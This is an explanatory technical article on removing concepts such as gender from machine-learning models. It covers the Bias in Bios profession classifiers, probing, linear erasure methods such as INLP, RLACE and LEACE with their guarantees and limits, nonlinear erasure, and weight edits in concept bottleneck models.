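# Does removing a named concept from a model's readout remove the capability or the bias?

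## What it means to remove a concept from a model

Concept removal is the attempt to take one idea or ability out of a trained machine-learning model while leaving the rest of the model working. A company might want to remove gender from its hiring software so that it does not influence decisions, or remove private or copyrighted text from a chatbot so that the chatbot does not reproduce it. Researchers also remove concepts to study a model. If the model's behaviour changes after the removal, that is some evidence that it relied on the concept. However, a method can stop one test from detecting a concept while another test still detects it, and the model's decisions may stay nearly as biased as before.

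Classifying people by profession illustrates most of the distinctions. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) describes classifiers trained to predict a person's profession from a short online biography, as recruiting software must do when it searches the web for candidates. The simplest classifier, which registers only which words occur in a biography, recognised 71% of the male surgeons in the test data but 54.5% of the female ones, although it was trained on profession labels and given no instruction to consider gender. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data and 11.6% of those it correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would start from a pool even more male than the data.

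De-Arteaga and colleagues tried the obvious repair of deleting words that reveal gender. They cut first names, pronouns and titles such as *mr* and *ms*, then retrained their classifiers. The differences between men and women shrank, and overall accuracy stayed about the same, but for some professions the difference remained large. A second set of classifiers, trained to predict gender from the cut-down text, was right 65.5% to 68.2% of the time on a sample where chance was 50%. The text still contained words like *women*, *husband* and *mother*. Such words are proxies, features that correlate with a concept and so can stand in for it.

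Some proxies are less obvious than *husband*. UT Austin's *Algorithms That Adjust for Worker Race, Gender Still Show Biases* (2023) describes later research by Maria De-Arteaga on profession classifiers that already included a correction for gender bias. The algorithm associated the word "empowerment" with women, and it was less likely to identify female surgeons as surgeons if they used that word. Someone listing gendered words to delete would probably not think of "empowerment", and De-Arteaga and colleagues had already concluded in 2019 that deleting every word correlated with gender would not be feasible.

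### The dataset and the TPR gap

The biographies, known as Bias in Bios, have become a standard test bed for concept removal. De-Arteaga and colleagues collected 397,340 of them, in English, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They cover 28 professions unevenly, with 118,400 professors and 1,406 rappers. Each biography opens with a sentence of the form "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The researchers took the profession label from that sentence and gave the classifier only the text that follows. They took gender from the pronouns, which yields two categories, and acknowledged that this erases people who fit neither. Later versions are slightly smaller because some of the web pages have disappeared; *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) used 393,423 biographies.

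The usual measure of bias on this dataset is the TPR gap. A classifier's true positive rate (TPR) for surgeons is the share of actual surgeons whom it labels as surgeons, and the gap is the difference in that rate between women and men. For a profession *y*:

Gap(*y*) = P(predicted *y* | woman, truly *y*) − P(predicted *y* | man, truly *y*)

For the surgeons above this comes to 0.545 − 0.71, or about −0.17. With 28 professions there are 28 gaps, and Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, combined them into one number by taking the root mean square:

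RMS gap = √( sum of Gap(*y*)² over all professions ÷ number of professions )

Squaring keeps a gap against women in surgery from cancelling a gap against men in nursing. It also gives large gaps more weight than a plain average would, which is the reason Romanov and colleagues gave for choosing it. Two professions with gaps of 0.30 and 0.10 have an average gap of 0.20 but an RMS gap of 0.22. A score of zero means the classifier recognises men and women equally well in every profession.

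The TPR gap describes a model's decisions and is only indirect evidence of what happens inside the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that one of their neural networks put weight on the word *women* even for professions with little or no gap. A model can evidently use gender without treating the two groups differently on this measure.

### Representations, readouts and probes

The network's intermediate computations show how gender survives the deletion of every *he* and *she*. A neural network processes a biography in layers, and each layer produces a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers, which is the representation of the biography at that layer. A readout is whatever turns a representation into an answer or into a description of the model. In the simplest arrangement, the readout is the network's last layer, which has one row of weights per profession. It computes a total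 for each profession by multiplying each number in the representation by the matching weight and adding the results, then picks the profession with the highest total.

A probe is a readout that a researcher adds from outside. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. The researcher trains a network on its own task, runs inputs through it, and records the representations, then trains a second, small classifier to predict some other property from them. For the biographies, that property would be gender. The probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. About 85% of the surgeons in the test data are men, so a probe that always predicts "man" is right about 85% of the time on surgeons. A trained probe that only matches this majority baseline gives no evidence that the representations encode gender.

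The choice of probe matters a great deal. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, as the profession readout does, while a nonlinear probe has intermediate layers and can detect combinations of those numbers. Ravfogel and colleagues edited a set of word vectors to hide gender from linear probes. Before the edit, a linear probe could distinguish male-leaning from female-leaning words perfectly. Afterwards it scored 49.3%, no better than chance, but a small neural network trained on the same edited vectors scored 85.0%.

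Belinkov points out that a strong probe may succeed by memorising its own training examples, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the network under study, so the strongest probe is not always the best choice. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a probe may have low accuracy because it is too weak to find a concept that is present, and that high accuracy does not show that the network uses the concept.

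The weights of a linear probe form a vector, which defines a direction in the space of representations. A representation's projection, or how far it extends along that direction, measures how strongly the concept is present. Much work on removal assumes that concepts correspond to such directions. Barez and colleagues consider this a useful approximation that holds in some settings. However, there are well-documented features that no single direction captures.

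The practice of removing a concept by deleting its direction owes a lot to Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. They studied word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word, in this case 300 numbers learned from Google News articles. They took ten pairs such as *she*/*he* and *mother*/*father*, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and computed the direction that accounts for most of the variation among the ten differences. Call it *g*. The gender bias of a word that ought to be neutral, such as *nurse*, was then its projection on *g*, and the remedy was to subtract exactly that part:

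*w* becomes *w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*, rescaled to its original length

A further step made each neutral word equally distant from both members of pairs like *grandmother* and *grandfather*. This reduced the bias to exactly zero by the authors' own measure, which uses such pairs. They also noticed another kind of bias that the measure misses. The vector for *receptionist* was closer to *softball* than to *football*, and they estimated that gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball*, although neither word refers to a gender. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) later showed that a classifier could still recover the words' original gender leanings from the edited vectors.

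### Where to intervene

A developer who wants to remove gender from the biography classifier can change the readout, the representation, or the network's weights and training data.

Editing the readout takes the least work, especially when the readout uses named concepts. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) built models with such readouts on top of existing image classifiers in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They learned a direction for each concept from examples with and without it, scored every image against these directions, and trained a linear readout on the scores alone. One of their models classifies skin lesions using eight such scores, including one for a bluish-white veil over the lesion. If a concept has a weight it should not have, a person can set that weight to zero without changing the representation. For example, a biography classifier of this design might have a gender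 score with a negative weight for the surgeon class, and the edit would change only that number.

Concept erasure instead changes the representation before any readout uses it. Ravfogel and colleagues train a linear probe for gender, delete the direction the probe relied on, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat. They trained 300 probes this way on biographies represented by BERT, a language model from Google. *LEACE* (2023) achieves the same kind of result with a single formula.

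For a fixed linear readout, erasing gender from the representation can be equivalent to editing the readout's weights. Let *x* be the representation, *P* the operation that deletes the gender directions, and *W* the readout's weight matrix. Then *W*(*Px*) = (*WP*)*x*, so using the original weights on the erased representation gives the same decisions as using the edited weights *WP* on the original representation. Ravfogel and colleagues used this identity to check how their method had changed a readout that works directly on word counts, and found that the weights for *ms.*, *mr.*, *his* and *her* changed most. The two interventions have different effects when a new readout is trained on the representation. After a weight edit, the new readout can still learn from the original *x*, including its gender information, whereas after erasure it has only *Px*.

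The remaining option is to change how the network learns. Deleting pronouns from the training biographies is a crude version. Romanov and colleagues instead added to the training loss a penalty that grows when the predicted probability of a person's true profession varies with the word embedding of that person's name. Only the penalty uses the names, so the finished classifier doesn't need them.

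Changing a trained large language model's weights to try to make it forget something is usually called unlearning. The term covers quite different things. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates removal, which aims to eliminate the influence of chosen training data on the model's parameters, from suppression, which targets the model's outputs. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, adds that suppression can act on the input, the hidden representation or the output scores, and that full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. So we can't tell which part of a model has changed just from knowing that its developer has "unlearned" something.

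### What "removed" can mean

Interventions at the same place in a model can also achieve different things. The weakest claim is that a stated class of predictors can no longer find the concept. This is called guardedness. A representation guards gender, for example, against a class of predictors if none of them predicts it better than a constant guess. Whether the claim holds depends on the class, as the 49.3% and 85.0% results for the word vectors illustrate, and on the data used to check it.

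A more ambitious claim is that the model does not use the concept. *LEACE* concedes that "use" is often vague, but says that a model uses gender only if its outputs carry information about gender. A more direct test is to change the concept in the input and see whether the output changes. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and swapped the pronouns and titles for those of the other gender. Between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predicted professions changed, depending on the type of classifier. This measures only the effect of those explicit markers, because words like "husband" and "empowerment" were left in. Another approach is to erase the concept inside the network and see how its behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* and found no correlation between how well a probe can detect a property and how much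 that property matters to the task.

The most demanding claim is that the concept cannot be brought back by further training.

The weakest of these claims can be true of the biography classifier while the next is false. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that guardedness holds on average over a whole dataset, so gender may be undetectable across all the biographies but detectable among the nurses. Suppose that the representations of women surgeons are slightly closer than those of male surgeons to some neighbouring profession, and that opposite shifts elsewhere cancel this out. A linear probe run on the full dataset would not detect gender, but the profession readout would still fail to recognise more of the women surgeons. Something like this seems to happen in practice. When *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's representations of the biographies, linear probes fell to chance, but the RMS gap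 fell only from 0.198 to 0.084. Whether the remaining gap counts as "using gender" is debatable, but who gets recognised as a surgeon still depends on gender to some degree.

A readout that has stopped using a concept may start using it again. If its weight on a gender score is set to zero, the readout ignores the score, but the score is still there, and the weight may return when the readout is retrained. Erasing gender from the representation gives better but still limited protection. In the same *LEACE* experiment, refitting the profession readout on the erased representations, which needed only the profession labels, raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%. It also raised the RMS gap from 0.084 to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the reduction in the gap.

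No method could guarantee that a concept like gender literally "cannot be brought back", because a network that had never encountered it could learn it from enough biographies that mention husbands and mothers. The claim makes sense if it means that further training should restore a removed concept no faster than it would teach the concept to a model that never had it.

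## What the mathematics guarantees

Guardedness is the removal claim best suited to proof because it specifies which predictors must fail. The guarantee therefore depends on the choice of predictors and on how one measures failure.

### Information and usable information

The entropy of a concept *Z*, written *H*(*Z*), measures how uncertain its value is. If *Z* takes two values with equal chance, its entropy is one bit. The mutual information between a representation *X* and the concept is the amount by which knowing *X* reduces that uncertainty:

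*I*(*X*; *Z*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *X*)

Here *H*(*Z* | *X*) is the uncertainty about *Z* that remains once *X* is known. Mutual information is zero exactly when *X* and *Z* are statistically independent, and then no predictor of any kind can use *X* to predict *Z* better than guessing without it.

The data processing inequality makes zero mutual information an attractive definition of erasure. For any function *t*, *I*(*t*(*X*); *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*), so processing *X* can only preserve or reduce its information about *Z*. The later layers of the biography classifier are functions of the earlier ones. If the representation at one layer were independent of gender, and later layers received no other input, the predicted profession would also be independent of gender, whatever weights those layers had.

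Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out two drawbacks of mutual information. It is hard to estimate from samples when the vectors are long, and it ignores how much computation is needed to extract the information. Their example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but someone who can't break the cipher learns nothing from them.

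Their alternative, V-information, counts only what a chosen family V of predictors can extract. Each predictor assigns probabilities to the possible values of *Z*, either after seeing *X* or without seeing it. Its log loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value, so confident mistakes are expensive. Let *H*ᵥ(*Z* | *X*) be the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can reach using *X*, and *H*ᵥ(*Z*) the lowest that any member can reach without it. Then:

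*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Z*) = *H*ᵥ(*Z*) − *H*ᵥ(*Z* | *X*)

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals mutual information. If V contains only logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum into a probability, it is how much the best logistic probe improves on the best constant guess. Xu and colleagues also proved that a sample gives a reliable estimate if V is simple enough, with an error that typically shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size.

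Under this definition, the data processing inequality no longer holds. Decrypting the messages adds no mutual information, but it raises their V-information for an ordinary reader from about zero to a large amount. Similarly, a layer can have no linearly usable information about gender even though a linear probe easily finds gender in a later layer computed from it. The argument for zero mutual information therefore doesn't automatically apply to linear erasure.

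Definitions of guardedness also differ in how they score a predictor. *Null It Out*, by Ravfogel and colleagues, uses accuracy and requires that no classifier in the chosen class beat the majority baseline. *LEACE*, by Belrose and colleagues, uses convex losses. Under its definition, a representation linearly guards a concept if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant prediction. A loss is convex if the average of the losses at several predictions is never below the loss at their average. Log loss, squared error and the hinge loss used in support vector machines are convex, but the number of wrong answers is not. For log loss alone, the condition amounts to zero V-information.

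### When every linear probe fails

Belrose and colleagues proved that the following conditions are equivalent, so a representation that meets one of them meets them all:

- *X* linearly guards *Z*.
- The mean of *X* is the same in every class of *Z*.
- Every component of *X* has zero covariance with every class label.
- Every linear score computed from *X* has the same average in every class.

Covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, and it is zero when there is no straight-line trend between them. For the biographies, the theorem means that if the average vector of the women's biographies equals the average vector of the men's, no logistic regression trained to detect gender will do better than assigning every biography the same probability.

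The proof that equal means are enough takes a few lines. Consider any linear predictor *b* + *WX* and any convex loss *L*. Jensen's inequality, which is the defining property of convex functions applied to averages, says that within each class the average loss is at least the loss at the average prediction. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction for a class is its prediction at that class's mean. Writing E for an average:

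E[ *L*(*b* + *WX*, *Z*) ] ≥ E[ *L*(*b* + *W* E[*X* | *Z*], *Z*) ] = E[ *L*(*b* + *W* E[*X*], *Z*) ]

The last step uses the assumption that every class has the same mean. The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that outputs *b* + *W* E[*X*] for every input. So each linear predictor does no better than some constant one.

For the converse, suppose the class means differ, and start from the best constant predictor under log loss. As the weights for a class change, the loss changes at a rate proportional to the difference between that class's mean and the mean of everything else. If this difference isn't zero, a small step in the right direction lowers the loss, so the representation was not guarded. The condition on the means is also a condition on covariance, because the covariance between a component of *X* and the indicator for class *j* equals the probability of class *j* times the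 difference between that class's mean and the overall mean.

A claim about infinitely many possible probes can therefore be checked by comparing averages. The guarantee is exact for the data used to compute those averages, but only approximate for new biographies, because their averages will differ a little.

### The smallest edit

Many edits equalise the class means. Replacing every vector with zeros does, and it also destroys everything else. LEACE is the edit of the form "multiply by a matrix and add a constant" that achieves linear guardedness with the smallest average squared change to the vectors:

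*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

*μ* is the mean of the representations. *W* is now a whitening matrix, which rescales and rotates the data so that all directions have equal variance and no two are correlated, and *W*⁺ undoes it. *P* projects the whitened vector onto the directions that correlate with the concept. The formula centres the vector, whitens it, isolates the part that covaries with the concept, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it from the original vector. Belrose and colleagues showed that this formula is optimal for a broad class of distance measures at once, so the developer doesn't have to choose one.

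With a two-valued concept the formula becomes easier to interpret. Let *c* be the vector of covariances between each component of *X* and the concept, and let *β* be the weights of the least-squares regression that predicts the concept from *X*. If no component is redundant, then:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *c* × [*β* · (*x* − *μ*)] ÷ (*β* · *c*)

The edit computes the regression's score for the concept and moves the vector along *c* by just enough to cancel the covariance.

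Earlier methods used orthogonal projections, which move each point to the nearest point of a fixed subspace. *LEACE* shows with a small example that this can change the data more than necessary. Let *X*₁ and *Z* be independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and let *X*₂ = *X*₁ + *Z*. The obvious orthogonal projection removes *Z* by setting *X*₂ to zero, a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces *X*₂ with *X*₁, which also removes *Z* but changes the data by only 1. This kind of projection, called oblique, can lengthen some vectors. When the researchers applied it at every layer of a network, the vectors at certain layers of some models grew until the output was meaningless. They fixed this by blending in an orthogonal projection where necessary.

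Two older methods search for the directions to delete by training predictors. The first is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the train-and-delete procedure from *Null It Out*. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) introduced the second, RLACE, which sets up a game between a linear predictor that tries to recover the concept and a projection that tries to stop it by deleting a fixed number of directions. For linear regression, a formula gives the exact solution, which is to delete the single direction *c*. INLP's first step deletes *β*, which generally points in a different direction, so INLP may need many more rounds and remove many more dimensions than necessary. For classification there is no such formula, so RLACE enlarges the set of allowed projections to a convex one, which makes the problem easier to optimise, and alternates between small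 improvements to the predictor and to the projection.

When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 without completing the erasure. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already reported that deleting one direction, the difference between the two class means, protected word vectors against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The theorem explains why, since that deletion makes the means equal.

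### An illustration with two numbers

This invented example is small enough to check by hand. Let the concept *Z* be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The representation has two components, *a* and *b*. Component *a* always equals *Z*, while *b* equals *Z* 90% of the time and −*Z* the other 10%. For example, *a* could represent a pronoun and *b* a proxy such as a gendered hobby.

Suppose a readout uses both components, and a developer sets the weight on *a* to zero. The readout still has *b*, and the sign of *b* matches *Z* 90% of the time.

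We now apply LEACE to the original pair. The covariance of *a* with *Z* is 1 and that of *b* with *Z* is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so *c* = (1, 0.8). A regression predicts *Z* perfectly from *a* alone, so *β* = (1, 0). The formula subtracts *a* × (1, 0.8), giving *a*′ = 0 and *b*′ = *b* − 0.8*a*.

| *Z* | *b* | Share of cases | *a*′ | *b*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 45% | 0 | +0.2 |
| +1 | −1 | 5% | 0 | −1.8 |
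| −1 | −1 | 45% | 0 | −0.2 |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | 0 | +1.8 |

When *Z* is +1, the mean of *b*′ is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0, and by symmetry it is also 0 when *Z* is −1. Because the means are equal, the covariance is zero and *b*′ linearly guards *Z*. A logistic regression predicting *Z* from *b*′ learns a constant. With a weight of zero on *b*′, its average log loss is 0.693 (using natural logarithms), the same as assigning each value of *Z* a probability of 0.5. A weight of 0.5 raises the loss to 0.704, and a weight of 1 raises it to 0.734.

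However, the sign of *b*′ still matches *Z* 90% of the time. A rule that predicts +1 when *b*′ is 0.2 or −1.8, and −1 otherwise, is right every time. So *b*′ contains the full bit of information about *Z*, whereas *b* alone contains only 0.53 bits. LEACE therefore protects *Z* from an unrestricted predictor less well in this case than deleting *a* would.

Logistic regression doesn't find the 90% rule because its loss depends on the size of its errors. Any weight on *b*′ that makes it slightly more confident in the 90% of cases where *b*′ has the right sign makes it nine times as confident, in the wrong direction, in the other 10%. Accuracy ignores the size of an error, so a rule that simply checks the sign of *b*′ still scores 90%. That rule is a linear classifier in the ordinary sense, since it compares a weighted sum with a threshold. The abstract of *LEACE* describes the method as preventing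 "all linear classifiers" from detecting a concept, but the theorem covers linear predictors judged by convex losses. By the accuracy standard of *Null It Out*, *b*′ is not linearly guarded.

Logistic regression and support vector machines both minimise convex losses, so after erasure neither should be able to recover the concept from the data used to fit LEACE. Testing with both instead of one does little more than check that the code works.

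The illustration depends on a lopsided distribution, in which a few large values balance many small ones. If the representations of the two classes were normally distributed with the same covariance, equal means would make the distributions identical, and no predictor could tell the classes apart. Real representations presumably lie somewhere between these two cases, and the theorem doesn't show where.

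### What a later classifier can recover

Developers usually want to keep gender out of a profession classifier trained on the edited vectors, not just to defeat a gender probe. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues argued that linear guarding would achieve this, because a network's last layer is linear and a linear layer cannot find gender in linearly guarded vectors. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) revisits that argument. It defines a representation as log-linearly guarded if its V-information about the concept is below a small number *ε*, where V is the family of log-linear models, such as logistic regression. It then examines how much the labels assigned by a log-linear model trained for another task can reveal about the concept.

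If the concept and the task both have two values, then under certain assumptions, guarding the representation also guards the task's output. The proof concerns simplified models that output only two probabilities, *δ* on one side of a linear boundary and 1 − *δ* on the other. Suppose a sentiment classifier of this kind labels each text positive or negative, and someone then tries to predict gender from the label. The predictor can follow the label, reverse it or ignore it. In each case, the classifier and predictor together are equivalent to a single model of the same kind applied directly to the representation. If the label could be used to predict gender, that single model could predict gender from the representation, which contradicts the assumption that the representation was guarded.

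The guarantee depends on the restriction to simplified models. In the two-number illustration, ordinary logistic regression gets no information about *Z* from *b*′, but a binary classifier that happens to label cases by the sign of *b*′ reveals *Z* 90% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, because a two-probability model can also use that sign, so *b*′ isn't guarded against the simplified family. However, erasure methods such as RLACE and LEACE guard against the ordinary family. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell acknowledged the mismatch for RLACE and applied the two-probability simplification after training.

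They also proved a version for accuracy. If the two groups are equally common overall, and no linear classifier predicts the concept with accuracy more than *ε* above chance, then the rates at which any binary linear classifier assigns its labels to the two groups differ by at most 4*ε*, summed over both labels. The groups need not be balanced within each label. For *b*′, the best linear rule beats chance by 0.4, so the bound is 1.6. The sign classifier reaches this bound because it labels 90% of one group positive and 10% of the other, a difference of 0.8 for each label. The bound is useful when the best linear rule is close to chance, which is a stronger premise than equal class means.

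With more than two labels, the protection can fail completely. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell found that the earlier argument breaks down at the final step of classification. The last layer's scores are linear in the representation, so they are as well guarded as the representation. But a multiclass classifier then converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax and picks the largest, and picking the largest of several scores is a nonlinear operation.

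Their construction uses four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane. Women are in the top right and bottom left clusters and men are in the other two, with equal numbers in each cluster. Both groups have their mean at the centre, so the points linearly guard gender. A softmax classifier then has four outputs whose weight vectors point into the four quadrants: *α*(1, 1), *α*(−1, 1), *α*(−1, −1) and *α*(1, −1), with *α* positive. A point at (1, 1) gets the scores 2*α*, 0, −2*α* and 0, so the first output has the highest probability, which is close to 1 when *α* is large. The predicted label therefore identifies the quadrant, and the quadrant determines the gender, so a second log-linear model only has to learn that labels one and three mean "woman".

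The general theorem applies to any data where linear boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of the concept. For such data, some multiclass log-linear classifier produces labels that reveal almost the full bit of information about the concept, no matter how well guarded the representation is. If four professions each occupied one of the four quadrants, an accurate profession classifier would leak the concept in this way.

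The researchers used the biographies to test whether real representations resemble this. They took BERT's vectors, applied RLACE until a log-linear model predicted gender at most 2% above the majority baseline, and trained two kinds of classifier on the result. Ordinary classifiers predicted professions, while adversarial ones were trained jointly with a gender predictor so that their labels would reveal as much about gender as possible. On 15 random pairs of professions, the adversarial binary classifiers leaked some gender information, although less than the original vectors contained, and the ordinary classifiers leaked much less than that. The researchers then gave the adversarial classifiers more labels, up to 64, and found that softmax classifiers with 4 to 8 labels were enough to recover gender almost perfectly.

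These classifiers learned their own labels instead of predicting professions, so the result shows how much a multiclass classifier could leak, not how much a typical one does. The finding is also less surprising because a softmax classifier followed by a gender predictor is, in effect, a small neural network with 4 to 8 hidden units, and linear erasure never offered protection against neural networks. It does refute the idea that adding only "linear" layers on top of guarded vectors keeps the whole pipeline safe.

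### Erasing against every predictor

Reducing the mutual information between the representation and the concept to zero would restore the guarantee of the data processing inequality, so no later layer could recover the concept. Belrose and colleagues doubted that this is feasible. They conjectured that preventing a general nonlinear predictor from recovering the concept, while preserving other content, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. They reasoned that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, the representation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody could efficiently find what to remove.

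This is a conjecture supported by a worst-case argument, and trained networks may not hide gender the way a cipher would. However, some practical evidence supported pessimism. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) extended the RLACE game to nonlinear predictors using kernels, functions that compare pairs of inputs and let a linear method draw curved boundaries. *LEACE* reports that erasers fitted with one kernel did not generalise well to others.

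How much could perfect erasure preserve, if one could carry it out? *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a ceiling for the case where the representation can take only finitely many values. Let *R* be the erased representation. If *R* is independent of *Z*, then:

*I*(*R*; *X*) ≤ *H*(*X* | *Z*)

Anything *R* retains about *X* must come from variation within each group of inputs that share a value of the concept. The paper assumes that no representation occurs in more than one group. Its method reaches the ceiling when the groups' distributions are permutations of each other, meaning that each group has the same list of probabilities, attached to different vectors.

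The two-number illustration meets these conditions. In each group, the pair (*a*, *b*) takes one value with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, so the ceiling is 0.47 bits. Replacing the pair with the product *ab* reaches that ceiling. Regardless of *Z*, the product is +1 if *b* kept its sign and −1 if it flipped, so no predictor can learn anything about the concept from it, and it preserves all other information. Unlike LEACE, this edit is nonlinear, and finding it required knowing how *a* and *b* arise.

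When the lists of probabilities differ, perfect erasure is still possible but falls short of the ceiling. The method maps each group onto a common distribution. Choosing the best mapping is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known, but a greedy approximation comes close. Knowing the distributions is the harder requirement. On real embeddings the researchers had to estimate them from samples, and they suspect that this caused a slight loss of content in one of their tests. The need to know the distributions fits the conjecture's exception for data whose origin is well understood.

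More recent work tries to learn the eraser. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) designed a method that removes nonlinear dependence on the concept gradually, so one can track how much useful content is lost. They found that less is lost in more capable models, whose representations are better disentangled.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) give conditions under which a learned eraser would be perfect. They assume that each representation is *X* = *f*(*U*, *Z*), where *Z* is the concept and *U* is everything else. The function *f* is unknown, but different pairs (*U*, *Z*) must produce different representations. They train an encoder to turn *X* into an erased version *R*, and a decoder to reconstruct *X* from *R* and the true value of *Z*. Since the decoder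 receives the concept separately, *R* can omit it but must contain everything else. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on statistical dependence between *R* and *Z*.

Their main theorem states that if reconstruction is perfect and *R* is fully independent of *Z*, then:

*I*(*X*; *R*) = *H*(*X* | *Z*) = *H*(*U*)

So no predictor can learn anything about the concept from *R*, and no other deterministic encoding independent of *Z* could retain more information. In the example of the product *ab*, *U* records whether *b* flipped, *R* equals *U*, and the decoder recovers *a* as *Z* and *b* as *Z* × *U*.

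This result does not refute the conjecture, which concerns whether anyone can reliably find an encoder that meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes that *R* and *Z* are independent, and the protection against nonlinear predictors follows directly from that assumption. The proof adds that nothing else is lost. Simai and colleagues say clearly that their training procedure, which works with finite samples, may not reach the ideal conditions. They bound the loss of other content when reconstruction is imperfect, but they give no matching bound on how much of the concept leaks when independence is imperfect. For a trained encoder, the evidence of erasure therefore still comes from dependence tests and probes.

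The theorem also assumes that *U* and *Z* are independent, meaning that the concept is unrelated to everything else in the representation. If they are dependent, erasing *Z* perfectly also removes some information about *U*. *R* can then retain at most *H*(*U* | *Z*), which is *H*(*U*) minus the mutual information between *U* and *Z*.

Simai and colleagues examined the consequences in a simulation. *U* consisted of three random numbers, and the concept had four values that depended on the first number to a degree the researchers could vary, from not at all to completely. They trained a new encoder at each of nine settings. At every setting, a nonlinear probe did little better than chance at predicting the concept from the erased representation, and the two numbers unrelated to the concept remained almost perfectly recoverable. More of the first number was lost as the concept depended on it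 more, though most of it survived at small and moderate levels of dependence. The encoders were trained with a heavy penalty on dependence between the representation and the concept. A lighter penalty would presumably have kept more of the first number and let more of the concept through.

The biographies violate the assumption, because *U* includes a person's profession and professions differ in their share of women. If the erased representation were independent of gender, any classifier using it would have to label the same proportion of women as of men as surgeons. In the data, a smaller share of the women than of the men are surgeons, so the classifier would have to miss some male surgeons, label some women who are not surgeons as surgeons, or both.

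## Experiments that set a concept's weight to zero

To erase gender from a representation, a developer must estimate how gender is distributed in it. Setting a weight to zero requires no such estimate, but the model must have a weight specific to gender. Ordinary networks rarely do, because each number in their representations usually contributes to many concepts. Concept bottleneck models are designed to have such weights.

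### A readout made of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. For a photograph of a bird, the first stage scores named concepts such as wing shape and eye colour, and the second predicts the species from those scores. Koh and colleagues proposed the design in 2020. Training it requires images labelled for every concept, and few datasets include such labels. The post-hoc version by Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoids most of this labelling by converting an existing network.

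The conversion begins by finding a vector for each concept. The researchers ran 50 pairs of images through the network, with and without the concept, and recorded the representations. They then fitted a support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximizes the gap between two sets of points. The concept vector *c* is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The images don't have to come from the network's training data. With a model like CLIP, which places images and text in the same space, the vector for stripes can be the text representation of "stripes", so no labelled images are needed.

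The next step is projection. An image with representation *x* gets this score for concept *i*:

*s*ᵢ = (*x* · *c*ᵢ) ÷ (*c*ᵢ · *c*ᵢ)

Finally, the researchers train a linear readout on these scores. The total for class *k* is:

total(*k*) = *b*ₖ + sum over concepts of *w*ₖᵢ*s*ᵢ

Training minimises the prediction errors plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty pushes many weights to zero, which leaves few enough concepts for a person to check.

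How much accuracy the model loses depends on the list of concepts. For skin lesions, a model converted with eight concepts nearly matched the original network. It had a 0.947 chance of ranking a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, against 0.963 for the original. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% even with 170 concepts. For such cases, the researchers added a residual path, a second linear readout trained on the full representation to correct the first one's errors. This raised accuracy to 68.0%.

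### Deleting "dog" from "table"

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested weight edits in ten situations where a concept that was useful in training was no longer useful in testing. In one, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, but the test photographs of tables did not. A readout trained on these photographs can learn to treat a dog as evidence for a table. The researchers set the weight of the dog score for the class "table" to zero.

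Another version of the experiment scales up the remaining positive weights for "table" to restore their original sum. Suppose these weights are 0.6 for dog, 0.3 for wood and 0.1 for chair. Deleting dog leaves a sum of 0.4, so the other two are multiplied by 2.5, giving 0.75 and 0.25. Without this step, the lower sum would put "table" at a disadvantage against the other classes.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the readout on images from the test conditions and measured its accuracy on further images of the same kind. A developer often has no such images, so this shows roughly how much there was to gain. The average accuracies over the ten situations were:

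| Model | Unedited | Weight set to zero | Set to zero and rescaled | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept scores only | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
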